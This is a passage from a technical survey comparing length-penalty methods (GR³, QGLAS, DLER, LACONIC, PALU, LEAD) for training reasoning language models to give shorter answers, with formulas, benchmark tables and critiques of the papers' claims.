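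Another drawback of multiplication, when rewards are graded, is that it shrinks the differences in reward between long responses. If two responses are both twice the average length and $\alpha$ is 0.33, rewards of 1 and 0.8 end up only 0.12 apart. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), which presents a small reasoning model, subtracts a bounded penalty instead, partly because subtraction preserves such differences.

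### Letting quality set the direction

Weng, Bi and colleagues argue in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (September 2026) that length should never decide whether training encourages or discourages a response. They applied GR³ with $\alpha = 0.3$ to stored groups of responses from open-ended tasks. GR³ reversed the sign of 11.73% of advantages, averaged over three kinds of graded reward, but only 0.30% when they converted the same rewards to 0 or 1.

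Their alternative, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), first computes an advantage $A_i^{q}$ from quality alone and then adds a bonus:

$$A_i=A_i^{q}+\lambda_g h_i$$

A response gets the bonus only if its $A_i^{q}$ is positive and it is shorter than the average response with a positive $A_i^{q}$. The factor $h_i$ rises from 0 to 1 as the response gets shorter, reaching 1 at half that average length. The group's weight $\lambda_g$ is larger when the good responses are similar in quality and smaller when some are clearly better. Since the bonus is never negative and goes only to responses that training already encourages, it can't change the sign of any $A_i^{q}$.

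Weng and colleagues compared it with GR³ and with NVIDIA's method from *Nemotron 3 Nano*, which adds a bonus for shortness within the group and an extra one for the shortest response if its quality is high enough. They set each method to shorten responses by about a third compared with training on quality alone, and averaged three benchmarks of instruction following, difficult requests and creative writing:

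| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Quality only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| NVIDIA's method | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

QGLAS kept nearly all the improvement from training on quality, while GR³ kept 75.5% of it on the smaller model and 70.2% on the larger. On Qwen3-4B, QGLAS beat GR³ on all three random seeds, by two to four points.

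To test how much the sign reversals matter, Weng and colleagues also trained with GR³ after setting each reversed advantage to zero. This raised the share of the improvement that GR³ kept from 75.5% to 86.8%, while responses stayed about as short. The reversals are therefore harmful, but they explain less than half of the gap between GR³ and QGLAS. A version of QGLAS with a fixed $\lambda_g$, which also preserves every sign, kept only 82.0%, so adjusting the bonus to each group matters too.

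### How far "without trade-offs" holds

In the summary that accompanies the ICML listing, Li and colleagues say that GR³ shortens responses while maintaining or improving performance. In maths this is true compared with plain GRPO, at the $\alpha$ they chose. Other values on the 1.5B model show where a trade-off begins:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% / 13,054 | 85.6% / 7,138 |
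| GR³, α = 0.10 | 43.2% / 10,759 | 88.2% / 3,419 |
| GR³, α = 0.20 | 45.1% / 10,174 | 88.9% / 2,838 |
| GR³, α = 0.33 | 45.2% / 8,381 | 89.3% / 2,214 |
| GR³, α = 0.50 | 40.5% / 7,923 | 87.1% / 1,705 |
| GR³, α = 1.00 | 34.9% / 6,316 | 83.0% / 848 |

Strengthening the penalty up to 0.33 saves tokens without reducing accuracy, so the first tokens removed are ones the model can spare. Beyond that, accuracy falls quickly, and at 1.00 the model does worse than under GRPO.

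On open-ended tasks, Weng and colleagues found that GR³ lost some of the improvement in quality at every setting. It kept 94.1% of the improvement with $\alpha$ at 0.1, but only 45.4% with $\alpha$ at 0.6. Every value they used passed the 99.9% calibration test, so passing the test does not rule out large losses when rewards are graded.

However, Weng and colleagues tested GR³ under less favorable conditions than Li and colleagues did in their chat test. They didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, and their values of $\alpha$ were at least 75 times larger than the one Li and colleagues used for chat. There was also much less excess length to remove, because training on quality alone had lengthened Qwen3-4B's responses by only 11%, whereas GRPO had roughly doubled response length in the chat test. Even with $\alpha = 0.1$, GR³ made responses 8% shorter than the untrained model's.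 QGLAS also lost quality at stronger settings, and at its strongest it cut length by 46% and kept 74.1% of the improvement.

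## DLER: a fixed length limit and changes to the optimiser

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute lost accuracy to the training algorithm, whereas GR³ attributes it to the reward. They used about the simplest possible length penalty, which gives no reward to any response longer than a fixed limit, and tried to recover the lost accuracy by changing how GRPO normalises, clips and samples. DLER is short for "Doing Length Penalty Right". NVIDIA published it in October 2025, three months before GDPO, which reuses its training problems and 4,000-token target.

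### A hard limit and a softer one

This penalty is called truncation. With a limit of $L_{\max}$ tokens, a response earns

$$r_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is right and } L_i\le L_{\max}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The software stops generating at the limit, so an overlong response never reaches its final answer. There is no length weight to choose, and all correct answers within the limit get the same reward. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) notes that ThinkPrune, an earlier method that trains under a hard limit, likewise gives responses that are already short no further incentive to shorten. Truncation also reduces the computing time needed for training, because no response can delay a batch by running to 30,000 tokens.

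The drawback, as with GDPO's length reward, is the abrupt drop at the limit. A right answer that runs one token over gets the full negative advantage of a failure if other responses in its group succeed. DAPO's overlong penalty makes the drop gradual. Li and colleagues give it as a term added to the reward, with a buffer of $L_C$ tokens below the limit:

$$p_i=\begin{cases}0 & L_i\le L_{\max}-L_C\\[2pt] \dfrac{L_{\max}-L_C-L_i}{L_C} & L_{\max}-L_C<L_i\le L_{\max}\\[2pt] -1 & L_i>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

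With a limit of 4,000 tokens and a buffer of 1,000, a response of 3,000 tokens loses no reward, one of 3,500 loses 0.5, and one of 4,000 or more loses 1. The penalty applies to wrong answers too, so inside the buffer the model has some incentive to keep them short.

Reports on plain truncation differ widely. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that it made training collapse. Gradients exploded, responses became longer on average, and many contained meaningless repetition. DAPO-style penalties shortened responses slowly. Li and colleagues trained the distilled 1.5B DeepSeek-R1 model with standard GRPO and a 4,000-token limit without these problems. It scored 32.5% on AIME 2024 with 3,419 tokens, compared with 30.0% and 16,531 tokens before training. Its accuracy was still lower than with ordinary GRPO, which reached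 41.0% with 12,885 tokens.

### Normalising over the batch

Liu and colleagues first measured how truncation affects the variance of GRPO's advantages. Before any training, they sampled 16 responses to each of 512 problems from the distilled 7B model and applied four length limits. The average variance was 0.29 at 16,000 tokens, 0.30 at 12,000, 0.32 at 8,000 and 0.40 at 4,000. They conclude that a tight limit makes the advantages noisier and therefore more biased.

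It is unclear what these figures measure, because the variance of a 0-or-1 reward can't exceed 0.25, or about 0.27 with the sample formula. They could be standard deviations, or variances taken after GRPO's normalisation, which are 1 for any group with mixed results and 0 for the rest. In the second case, they would only show the share of groups with mixed results.

The paper's proof that more variance means more bias doesn't work either. It treats each reward as a true value plus random noise $\epsilon_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and defines bias as the expected advantage minus $\epsilon_i$. For small $\epsilon_i$, the formula in the proof comes to roughly

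$$\text{bias}\approx\epsilon_i\left(\frac1\sigma-1\right)$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ of a 0-or-1 reward is always well below 1, and in that range the bias shrinks as $\sigma$ grows, from about $2.3\,\epsilon_i$ at $\sigma=0.3$ to $1.5\,\epsilon_i$ at $\sigma=0.4$. The last step assumes instead that the bias grows with $\sigma$.

The remedy has a better justification than the proof. DLER subtracts the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, but divides by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch:

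$$A_i=r_i-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{group}}(r),\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

Batch normalisation divides every group's advantages by the same number, so it is equivalent to Dr. GRPO's change to the advantage, apart from an overall rescaling. This matters under a tight limit because many groups split unevenly between successes and failures. If only one response in 16 happens to finish in time, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 for each success in an evenly split group. With batch normalisation, the lone success gets less than twice the advantage of a success in the evenly split group, instead of nearly four times.

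In training runs with a 4,000-token limit, AIME 2024 accuracy kept falling under GRPO. With batch normalisation, it began to recover after about 100 steps and was around three points higher than under GRPO at about the same response length. It remained below the model's accuracy before training.

### Letting rare words become more likely

The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, also collapsed. When entropy is close to zero, the responses in a group are nearly identical, so comparing them provides little training signal.

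Liu and colleagues suspected that clipping was the cause. It affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of these were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which tend to open a new line of reasoning. Clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so in absolute terms it restricts unlikely tokens much more. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the gradient that was raising it.

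DLER borrows clip-higher from DAPO, raising the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaving the lower limit at 0.8. With this change, entropy dropped at first, then recovered and even rose.

DLER protects these words even though Wu and colleagues blame them for much of the growth in length on easy problems. The finished model still used far fewer of them. On AIME 2024, the average fell from 207 such words per response to 51. The number of reasoning steps, counted as blocks of text separated by blank lines, also fell, from 461 to 118, so the rate hardly changed, from 0.45 per step to 0.43. Most of the cut was in wrong answers, which went from 736 steps to 131, while right answers went from 245 to 108. DLER's model apparently still checks its work about as often, but stops much sooner when it isn't making progress.

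Clip-higher did not stop entropy from falling when Wu and colleagues combined it with their own method, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, so they added a drift penalty on the small set of tokens whose probabilities were most closely tied to their advantages. AIME 2024 accuracy was 52.2% with the penalty and 47.9% without it.

### Dropping prompts with identical rewards

At the start of training, all 16 responses scored zero for nearly half the prompts, mostly because every response ran past the limit. Later, all 16 got full marks for close to 40% of prompts. DLER discards both kinds of prompt and draws new ones until the batch is full, using another technique from DAPO called dynamic sampling.

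Without dynamic sampling, response length settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. With it, length fell quickly and then climbed back towards 4,000. According to Liu and colleagues, the early plateau occurred because easy prompts came to dominate the batch and the model overfitted to very short answers.

That can't be quite right, because an all-correct group has advantages of zero, before and after batch normalisation, so it can't teach the model to be brief. Its effect must be indirect. If half the prompts in a batch of 512 have identical rewards, the update depends only on the other 256. The zeros also lower the batch's standard deviation, which makes the remaining advantages about 1.4 times as large. Larger, noisier updates could plausibly make a model settle too early, but the paper doesn't test this.

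Dynamic sampling requires the model to generate responses that training then discards. Wu and colleagues object to the delays this causes and instead estimate from recent batches how many extra prompts they will need. A 4,000-token limit at least means that each discarded response takes fairly little computation. The limit also keeps some questions out of training, because a question that the model can solve only in 10,000 tokens contributes nothing until the model finds a solution short enough to fit.

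### What the full recipe achieved

Liu and colleagues trained the two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on the DeepScaleR problems with a 4,000-token limit, running the 7B model for 450 steps. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens, and the last column averages the tokens over five maths benchmarks:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH | OlympiadBench | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
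| 1.5B | None | 29.8% / 16,916 | 84.3% / 5,500 | 44.1% / 11,620 | 10,499 |
| | DLER | 34.4% / 3,551 | 87.0% / 1,652 | 48.3% / 2,563 | 2,466 |
| | Difficulty-aware DLER | 34.4% / 2,888 | 86.7% / 1,484 | 48.7% / 2,109 | 2,106 |
| 7B | None | 55.4% / 13,241 | 93.6% / 3,999 | 58.2% / 8,837 | 7,747 |
| | DLER | 55.6% / 3,230 | 94.2% / 1,634 | 60.5% / 2,592 | 2,405 |
| | Difficulty-aware DLER | 53.9% / 2,878 | 94.2% / 1,481 | 61.2% / 2,296 | 2,167 |

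The smaller model's responses became 77% shorter and the larger model's became 69% shorter, and accuracy did not fall on any benchmark.

The researchers added the three remedies one after another, so the runs don't show what clip-higher or dynamic sampling would do alone. Other recipes can also shorten responses with little or no loss of accuracy. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the truncation reward but dropped both the group normalisation and the penalty for drifting from a reference model. This reduces the method to supervised training on the model's own responses that are correct and short enough. Over five maths benchmarks, the 1.5B model's responses shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, and accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. The 7B model's responses shrank by 70%, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

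Shorter responses also let a developer sample more of them in the same time. The original 7B model took 93 seconds on average to generate one response to an AIME question. The DLER model generated 256 in parallel in 85 seconds, and at least one was right for 83.3% of the questions. The original model needed 16 responses and 221 seconds to reach the same figure. The extra responses help only if there is a way to pick out a correct one.

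In the same data, the original model solved 83.3% of the questions at least once in 16 responses, while the DLER model solved 75.2%. With four responses, the figures were 77.8% and 66.7%. The two models are about equally accurate on a single attempt, so DLER has evidently made the model more consistent on some questions and less likely to solve others at all.

### Other penalties under the same optimiser

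If optimisation is the real problem, a more sophisticated length penalty should add little once the optimisation is fixed. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 7B model by replacing truncation with three other penalties. The first follows a cosine curve around the target length. The second, L1-Max, penalises responses that exceed a maximum length, and the third, Laser, uses a step-shaped reward with a target length.

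None of them achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and length than the DLER recipe had. Some gave longer, more accurate responses, and others gave shorter, less accurate ones. Laser with DLER's optimiser was more accurate than the original released Laser models, with similar or shorter responses. This comparison is the best evidence for NVIDIA's diagnosis, because the training recipe changes while the length reward stays much the same.

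The test covers a narrow range of penalties, however. All four are built around a target length, here 4,000 tokens. None compares responses within a group, as the penalties of Kimi k1.5 and Arora and Zanette do. Dividing by the standard deviation causes the most trouble for these group-based penalties, so a better optimiser might help them more, or give them a different trade-off between accuracy and length.

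### Tighter limits and merged weights

The difficulty-aware version in the table is a finished DLER model trained for another 150 steps. Questions that the model gets right more than half the time have a limit of 2,000 tokens, and the rest keep the limit of 4,000. This cut token use by another 15% on the smaller model and 10% on the larger, although the larger model's AIME score fell by 1.7 points.

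Liu and colleagues also applied DLER to a stronger model, NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, with a limit of 6,000 tokens. Average length fell from 5,996 tokens to 2,735, but AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attributed the drop in accuracy to the public training problems, which may be too easy for a model already trained on better private data.

Merging the DLER model with the original recovered the lost accuracy. The merge took the largest quarter of DLER's parameter changes, multiplied them by 0.7 and added them to the original model. AIME accuracy returned to 66.7%, and average length over the five benchmarks was 3,237 tokens, still 46% below the original. But the merged model's AIME responses were 30% longer than the DLER model's, at 5,013 tokens instead of 3,867. The recovery is therefore just as consistent with a simpler explanation, that DLER had cut responses to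 the hardest questions too far.

### Three measurements of the same model

NVIDIA released the trained 7B model, and two other groups tested it. Both had a method of their own to compare it with. They also measured the starting model:

| Tested by | AIME 2024, before → after (%) | AIME 2024 tokens after | AIME 2025, before → after (%) | MATH, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 55.4 → 55.6 | 3,230 | not reported | 93.6 → 94.2 |
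| Li and colleagues | 52.4 → 49.5 | 3,272 | 39.4 → 35.6 | 92.1 → 93.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | 55.1 → 50.6 | 3,241 | 39.9 → 33.6 | 92.2 → 92.4 |

The evaluation settings were similar. All three groups sampled at a temperature (the randomness of token choice) of 0.6 and allowed about 32,000 tokens. NVIDIA averaged its results over 16 responses per question, and the others used 32. Wu and colleagues also restricted each choice to the 20 most probable tokens and worded the prompt differently. Prompt wording can't easily explain Li and colleagues' result, because their sample prompts use the same instruction as the example on NVIDIA's *DLER* code page.

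AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so NVIDIA's score is based on 480 responses. The standard error from sampling alone could be as high as 2.3 points for NVIDIA's score and 1.6 for the other groups' scores. The gap of five or six points between NVIDIA's score for the DLER model and the other two is hard to explain by chance. The groups probably tested the same model, since the average lengths agree to within about 1%. Differences in software versions or in the programs that check answers could have caused the gap.

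The changes from before to after training are closer together, at +0.2, −2.9 and −4.5 points. Weighted by the number of responses, they average to a loss of about three points, and with this much noise none of the three clearly differs from that average. The AIME 2025 results are stronger evidence of a loss, because both outside groups found one, of 3.8 and 6.3 points, and NVIDIA reported no result that contradicts them. However, the two groups aren't fully independent, because both include researchers from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu.

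All three groups found that DLER raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME 2024, by between 4.3 and 5.8 points. DLER also makes responses far shorter. On the 7B model, it maintains accuracy on easier problems but most likely loses a few points on the hardest ones.

That weakens the claim that the penalty hardly matters. Wu and colleagues trained the 7B model with their own recipe under two limits. With 4,000 tokens it scored 54.8% on AIME 2024, four points above DLER in the same evaluation and with slightly shorter responses. With 8,000 tokens it scored 62.6%, so the training recipe clearly makes a difference, but a smaller one than the limit. A plain truncation run by Li and colleagues supports this. The 1.5B model reached 32.5% with truncation and standard GRPO, and 34.3% with DLER, which used 12% more tokens in their evaluation. All of DLER's changes to the optimiser may therefore have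 added less than two points.

### Shortening from a short context alone

Many experiments on length penalties share a condition that could account for much of the shortening. They start from a model trained to write up to 16,000 or 24,000 tokens and then train it further with a much smaller context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, isolated this effect. They took DeepScaleR, the 1.5B model, and trained it for up to 500 steps by GRPO with a 4,000-token window, rewarding only correctness. They compared it with methods that had an explicit length objective and the same window, averaging over five maths benchmarks:

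| Training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 5,118 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 53.6 | 3,775 |
| ThinkPrune | 53.4 | 4,004 |
| LAPO | 53.3 | 4,127 |
| L1-Max | 48.0 | 1,828 |

Plain GRPO shortened responses by 26%, more than ThinkPrune or LAPO did, and was slightly more accurate than either. Only L1-Max produced much shorter responses, but its accuracy was considerably lower. The GRPO run used truncation, since a response that didn't fit in the window received zero reward, although Wang and colleagues describe the run as having no length objective.

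A researcher who trains with a new penalty in a 4,000-token window and compares the result only with the untrained model will therefore credit the penalty with reductions in length that the window caused. The proper control is a run with the same window and no penalty. Wu and colleagues ran nearly that control for Dynamic Outlier Truncation, with an 8,000-token cap. When they removed outlier truncation but kept the cap and everything else, the 1.5B model's AIME 2024 responses still shrank from 15,498 tokens to 6,879, and accuracy was only 0.7 points lower than with the full method. The full method shortened responses to 5,151 tokens, so the outlier rule was responsible for about a sixth of the shortening. GR³ does better on this test. Li and colleagues gave plain GRPO the same 16,384-token cap, and GR³ still produced much shorter responses.

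Training in a short window made accuracy erratic and then caused it to decline, while entropy dropped quickly, much as NVIDIA had seen with GRPO. To see why, Wang and colleagues took correct responses of up to 8,000 tokens from the starting model and cut them off at 4,000. About 29% then failed the check, most because they had lost only the final answer or the last few steps. GRPO would have discouraged every token in those responses, including the correct reasoning. Their method, which exempts some of those steps from the penalty, reached 54.5% with 3,407 tokens.

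The tests for these runs allowed only 8,000 tokens per response, which probably favoured all the shorter models. DeepScaleR scored 33.8% on AIME 2024 under that limit, but 40.3% when Wu and colleagues allowed it 32,768. GRPO in the short window scored 38.8%, five points above the starting model, but some or all of that gain may come from finishing within 8,000 tokens.

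## LACONIC and related methods: length as a constraint

DLER applies the same 4,000-token limit to every response. A developer who pays for computing time may care more about the average length, and usually can't tell in advance which length weight λ will produce the average they want. LACONIC lets the developer choose the average length and adjusts λ during training to reach it. PALU instead minimizes response length while keeping accuracy at or above a set minimum.

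### From a token budget to a length weight

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, look for the model with the highest expected reward among those whose average response fits a budget of $B$ tokens:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[L]\le B$$

The budget applies to the average response length because some questions need much more reasoning than others. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model can use 500 on an arithmetic problem and 3,500 on an olympiad problem. A limit of 2,000 on each response would rule out the olympiad solution and leave 1,500 tokens unused on the arithmetic problem.

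The usual way to solve such a problem is to form its Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective and gives it a multiplier, λ, that can't be negative:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{B}-1\right)$$

The bracketed term is the overshoot as a fraction of the budget, so an average of 3,000 tokens against a budget of 2,000 gives 0.5. The solution is the $\theta$ that maximises this expression together with the λ that minimises it. A larger λ lowers the expression when the average response is over budget, so λ should rise in that case and fall, until it reaches zero, when the average is under budget. At any fixed λ, the expression applies an ordinary length penalty of $\lambda/B$ per token.

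LACONIC alternates between a GRPO step with λ held fixed and an update of λ, known as the dual update:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\left(\lambda+\eta\left(\frac{\bar L}{B}-1\right),\,0,\,\Lambda\right)$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average length in the batch, $\eta$ is a step size and $\Lambda$ is a ceiling. Suppose the budget is 2,000, $\eta$ is 0.01 and λ has reached 0.100. Five batches might change it like this:

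| Batch average (tokens) | Overshoot | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | +0.50 | +0.005 | 0.105 |
| 2,400 | +0.20 | +0.002 | 0.107 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.107 |
| 1,600 | −0.20 | −0.002 | 0.105 |
| 1,200 | −0.40 | −0.004 | 0.101 |

λ moves slowly. If responses settled at 10% under budget, it would take about 100 steps to fall from 0.1 to zero, and 0.01 is the largest step size that Liu and colleagues tested. With the smallest, 0.001, it would take 1,000 steps, more than three times the length of a typical run in the paper.

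### Why the penalty starts at the budget

Used directly as the reward, the Lagrangian gives each response $r-\lambda(L-B)/B$. Removing a token then always raises the reward slightly, even in a wrong answer of five tokens. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct this way with a budget of 550 tokens, training accuracy fell from 40% to 8% and the average response shrank to fewer than 10 tokens.

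The model later recovered, and its final accuracy of 37.2% matched LACONIC's. It presumably recovered because λ falls once responses are under budget, and when λ reaches zero, the reward depends only on correctness. A fixed penalty doesn't fall when responses get shorter, so it doesn't allow this kind of recovery.

LACONIC avoids the collapse by charging only for tokens beyond the budget:

$$r-\lambda\max\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\,0\right)$$

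A wrong answer now earns no extra reward for being shorter than the budget $B$. Liu and colleagues recommend capping the penalty weight at $\Lambda=B/(L_{\max}-B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum response length in training, to keep a long correct answer from scoring below a short wrong one. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1/3, and a correct answer of 3,900 tokens still earns about 0.03.

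But this change weakens the case for an average budget. The 3,500-token olympiad solution loses reward whenever λ is above zero, even if short answers elsewhere keep the average at exactly 2,000.

*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had described a nearly identical method two months earlier, and its training curves suggest how much this matters. The distilled 1.5B DeepSeek-R1 model was trained with a target average of 4,000 tokens. λ rose from 0.1, peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450. By the end, the target had in effect become a limit on each response, since almost every training response was under 4,000 tokens and the average was about 2,000, half the target.

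### What LACONIC achieved

Liu and colleagues capped responses at 4,000 tokens in training and 32,000 in testing. The averages below cover four maths benchmarks:

| Model | Training | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | None | 51.1 | 5,176 | 38.8% / 8,140 |
| | GRPO | 48.4 | 3,484 | 29.6% / 6,122 |
| | LACONIC, B = 2,000 | 50.3 | 2,462 | 34.8% / 3,976 |
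| | LACONIC, B = 1,000 | 47.1 | 1,643 | 28.1% / 2,665 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | None | 46.7 | 9,940 | 30.0% / 15,218 |
| | GRPO | 44.5 | 4,892 | 25.8% / 9,090 |
| | LACONIC, B = 1,500 | 44.6 | 2,914 | 24.2% / 5,140 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 55.0 | 2,042 | 37.5% / 2,918 |
| | LACONIC, B = 1,000 | 52.2 | 1,096 | 30.4% / 1,643 |

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, LACONIC halved the length of DeepScaleR's responses. Average accuracy fell by less than a point, though accuracy on AIME fell by four. GRPO, with the same 4,000-token cap but no length penalty, achieved 62% of that reduction on DeepScaleR and 72% of LACONIC's reduction on the distilled model. LACONIC's additional reductions are still substantial. They came with better accuracy than GRPO on DeepScaleR, but with a 2.8-point loss on Qwen3-8B.

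All these test averages exceed the budget. Average length settled near the budget during training, but that was on the training questions, with responses capped at 4,000 tokens. The harder questions and looser cap in testing raised the averages, so a developer would have to measure the trained model's response lengths on their own mix of questions and perhaps choose a lower budget to compensate.

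Whether λ needs to adapt is less clear. With a budget of 1,000, Liu and colleagues tried three fixed values on DeepScaleR. The largest, 0.05, gave responses of about the same length as LACONIC's but accuracy of only 41.5%, compared with 47.1%. Li, Ma and colleagues found smaller differences on a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which scored 75.5% with 19,553 tokens before training:

| Target | Fixed λ | Adaptive λ |
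|---|---|---|
| 12,000 tokens | 73.5% / 15,953 | 74.6% / 14,428 |
| 8,000 tokens | 69.9% / 12,072 | 70.1% / 12,042 |

With the tighter target, adapting λ made almost no difference. These runs allowed about 32,000 tokens in training, so a short cap can't explain the reduction in length. In testing, they also missed their targets by more than LACONIC missed its budgets.

### PALU and a floor on accuracy

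Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, turn the problem round. Their method, performance-aware length updating (PALU), gives each question $q$ its own length limit $L$ and makes that limit as small as possible while accuracy stays above a floor $C$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,L}\ L\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(\theta,L,q)\ge C$$

$R$ is the share of responses that reach the right answer within the limit, and $C$ is the accuracy floor, set to 0.8 in the experiments. The Lagrangian is $L+\lambda(C-R)$. When $R$ is below $C$, λ grows, which favours a looser limit and more training on that question. When $R$ is above $C$, λ shrinks and the limit tightens.

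The actual algorithm has no λ. Each time a question comes round, PALU looks up the model's pass rate from the previous epoch (pass through the training data) and applies a simple rule:

$$L\leftarrow\begin{cases}L-\alpha_\tau & \text{if the pass rate was at least } C\\ L_{\max} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The step $\alpha_\tau$ is the difference in length between the longest correct answer in a group and a shorter correct one. The main experiment uses $\tau=0.5$, which makes the step the longest length minus the median length.

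Suppose the limit is 16,000 tokens and seven of eight responses are correct, and those seven are 2,000, 2,500, 3,000, 3,500, 4,000, 5,000 and 8,000 tokens long. The pass rate is 87.5% and the step is 4,500, so the limit drops to 11,500, which cuts off none of the correct responses. If the next epoch produces the same lengths, the limit drops to 7,000 and the longest correct response no longer fits. Unless the model has learned a shorter solution by then, the pass rate falls to 75% and the limit returns to 16,000.

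PALU departs from the theory in several places. In the derived updates, λ also controls how strongly the model trains on each question, but PALU trains on all of them with ordinary GRPO. PALU also relies on the old pass rate, which Gao and colleagues call a conservative estimate because models usually improve during training. However, that rate was measured under the previous, looser limit, so it can overstate the model's pass rate under the new one.

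PALU's step size can also take accuracy below the floor. Its derivation assumes that the length limit is already close to the longest correct answer, where a cut of $\alpha_\tau$ loses roughly a fraction $\tau$ of the correct answers. With $\tau=0.5$, one cut could lower accuracy on a question from 90% to 45%. PALU therefore corrects a breach of the floor only after it happens.

For some questions, no limit satisfies the constraint. If a model solves a problem only 30% of the time with 16,000 tokens, λ would in theory keep growing, but PALU leaves the limit at 16,000, so in practice the accuracy floor determines which questions are easy enough to have their answers shortened. The floor also permits some loss of accuracy, since the solve rate on a question the model always solved can fall to 80% without any correction.

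After 20 epochs of training on 12,000 maths problems, the distilled 1.5B DeepSeek-R1 model's average accuracy on five benchmarks had risen from 48.6% to 56.2%, and its average response length had fallen from 10,280 tokens to 3,537. On AIME 2024, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 40.0% and its average length fell from 16,590 tokens to 7,132. Its accuracy fell only on Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, from 26.0% to 24.2%.

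The accuracy gain probably comes from reinforcement learning itself. In the GR³ experiments, plain GRPO with a cap of about 16,000 tokens brought the same starting model to around 40% on AIME, but its responses were about 13,000 tokens long. PALU's contribution is reaching that accuracy with much shorter responses.

PALU's per-question limits also helped when Gao and colleagues trained on a mixture of maths, logic and science. The 1.5B model's science responses averaged about 6,500 tokens before training. PALU shortened them, but two rival methods with a fixed 8,000-token target barely did.

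LACONIC suits a service that must divide a fixed amount of computing time among many requests and can accept some loss of accuracy. PALU suits a service where mistakes have serious consequences and saving tokens is secondary. Both methods act only during training, so a service that must answer within a certain time still needs a hard cap on the length of each response.

### LEAD and a moving target

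LEAD also calculates the length weight during training instead of having the developer choose it, though it uses neither a budget nor a floor. Wei and colleagues find two faults in combining rewards before normalising them: the length weight cancels in all-correct and all-wrong groups, and in mixed groups the reward with the larger spread dominates the other. LEAD therefore normalises the rewards separately, as GDPO does, but it also changes their weights during training because Wei and colleagues think the best balance shifts as the model learns.

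LEAD scores each reward $k$ by how much it varies and how far it is from its maximum:

$$\Psi_k\propto\frac{\sigma_k}{|\mu_k|}\times\frac{M_k-\mu_k}{M_k-m_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the reward's mean and standard deviation over the batch, and $m_k$ and $M_k$ are its lowest and highest possible values. The weights are proportional to these scores, smoothed over roughly the last 20 steps. Early in training, accuracy might be 45% and the length reward might average 0.3 on its scale from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Length then gets a weight of 0.49. Later, with accuracy at 70% and a length reward of 0.85 that varies by 0.2, its weight is 0.08.

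Because the formula divides by the mean, the length score becomes very large whenever the average length reward is close to zero, regardless of how useful that reward is. The smoothing and a minimum weight of 0.3 on correctness limit this effect.

The length reward depends on a target $L_q^*$ for each question, which is the average length of the model's current right answers, with a minimum of 1,000 tokens:

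$$r_{\text{len}}=\max\left(-1,\ 1-\frac{|L-L_q^*|}{L_q^*}\right)$$

If the target is 3,000 tokens, responses of 2,000 and 4,000 both earn 0.67. When every answer is wrong, LEAD sets the target to the training cap, which encourages longer attempts.

A reward centred on the average length of right answers does not generally favour shorter ones, and the experiments support this. The 1.5B model averaged 3,141 tokens with the length weight at zero. With the full method, it averaged 3,714 tokens and was 2.8 points more accurate. The 4,000-token training cap evidently caused most of the shortening, and LEAD's length reward seems to have kept the answers from becoming too short. When Wei and colleagues raised the cap to 8,000, LEAD's average rose to 5,620 tokens and its accuracy rose by another point.

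LEAD used more tokens than GDPO, mainly on difficult questions. The increase was 3.4 times as large on questions that the starting model never solved as on those it always solved.

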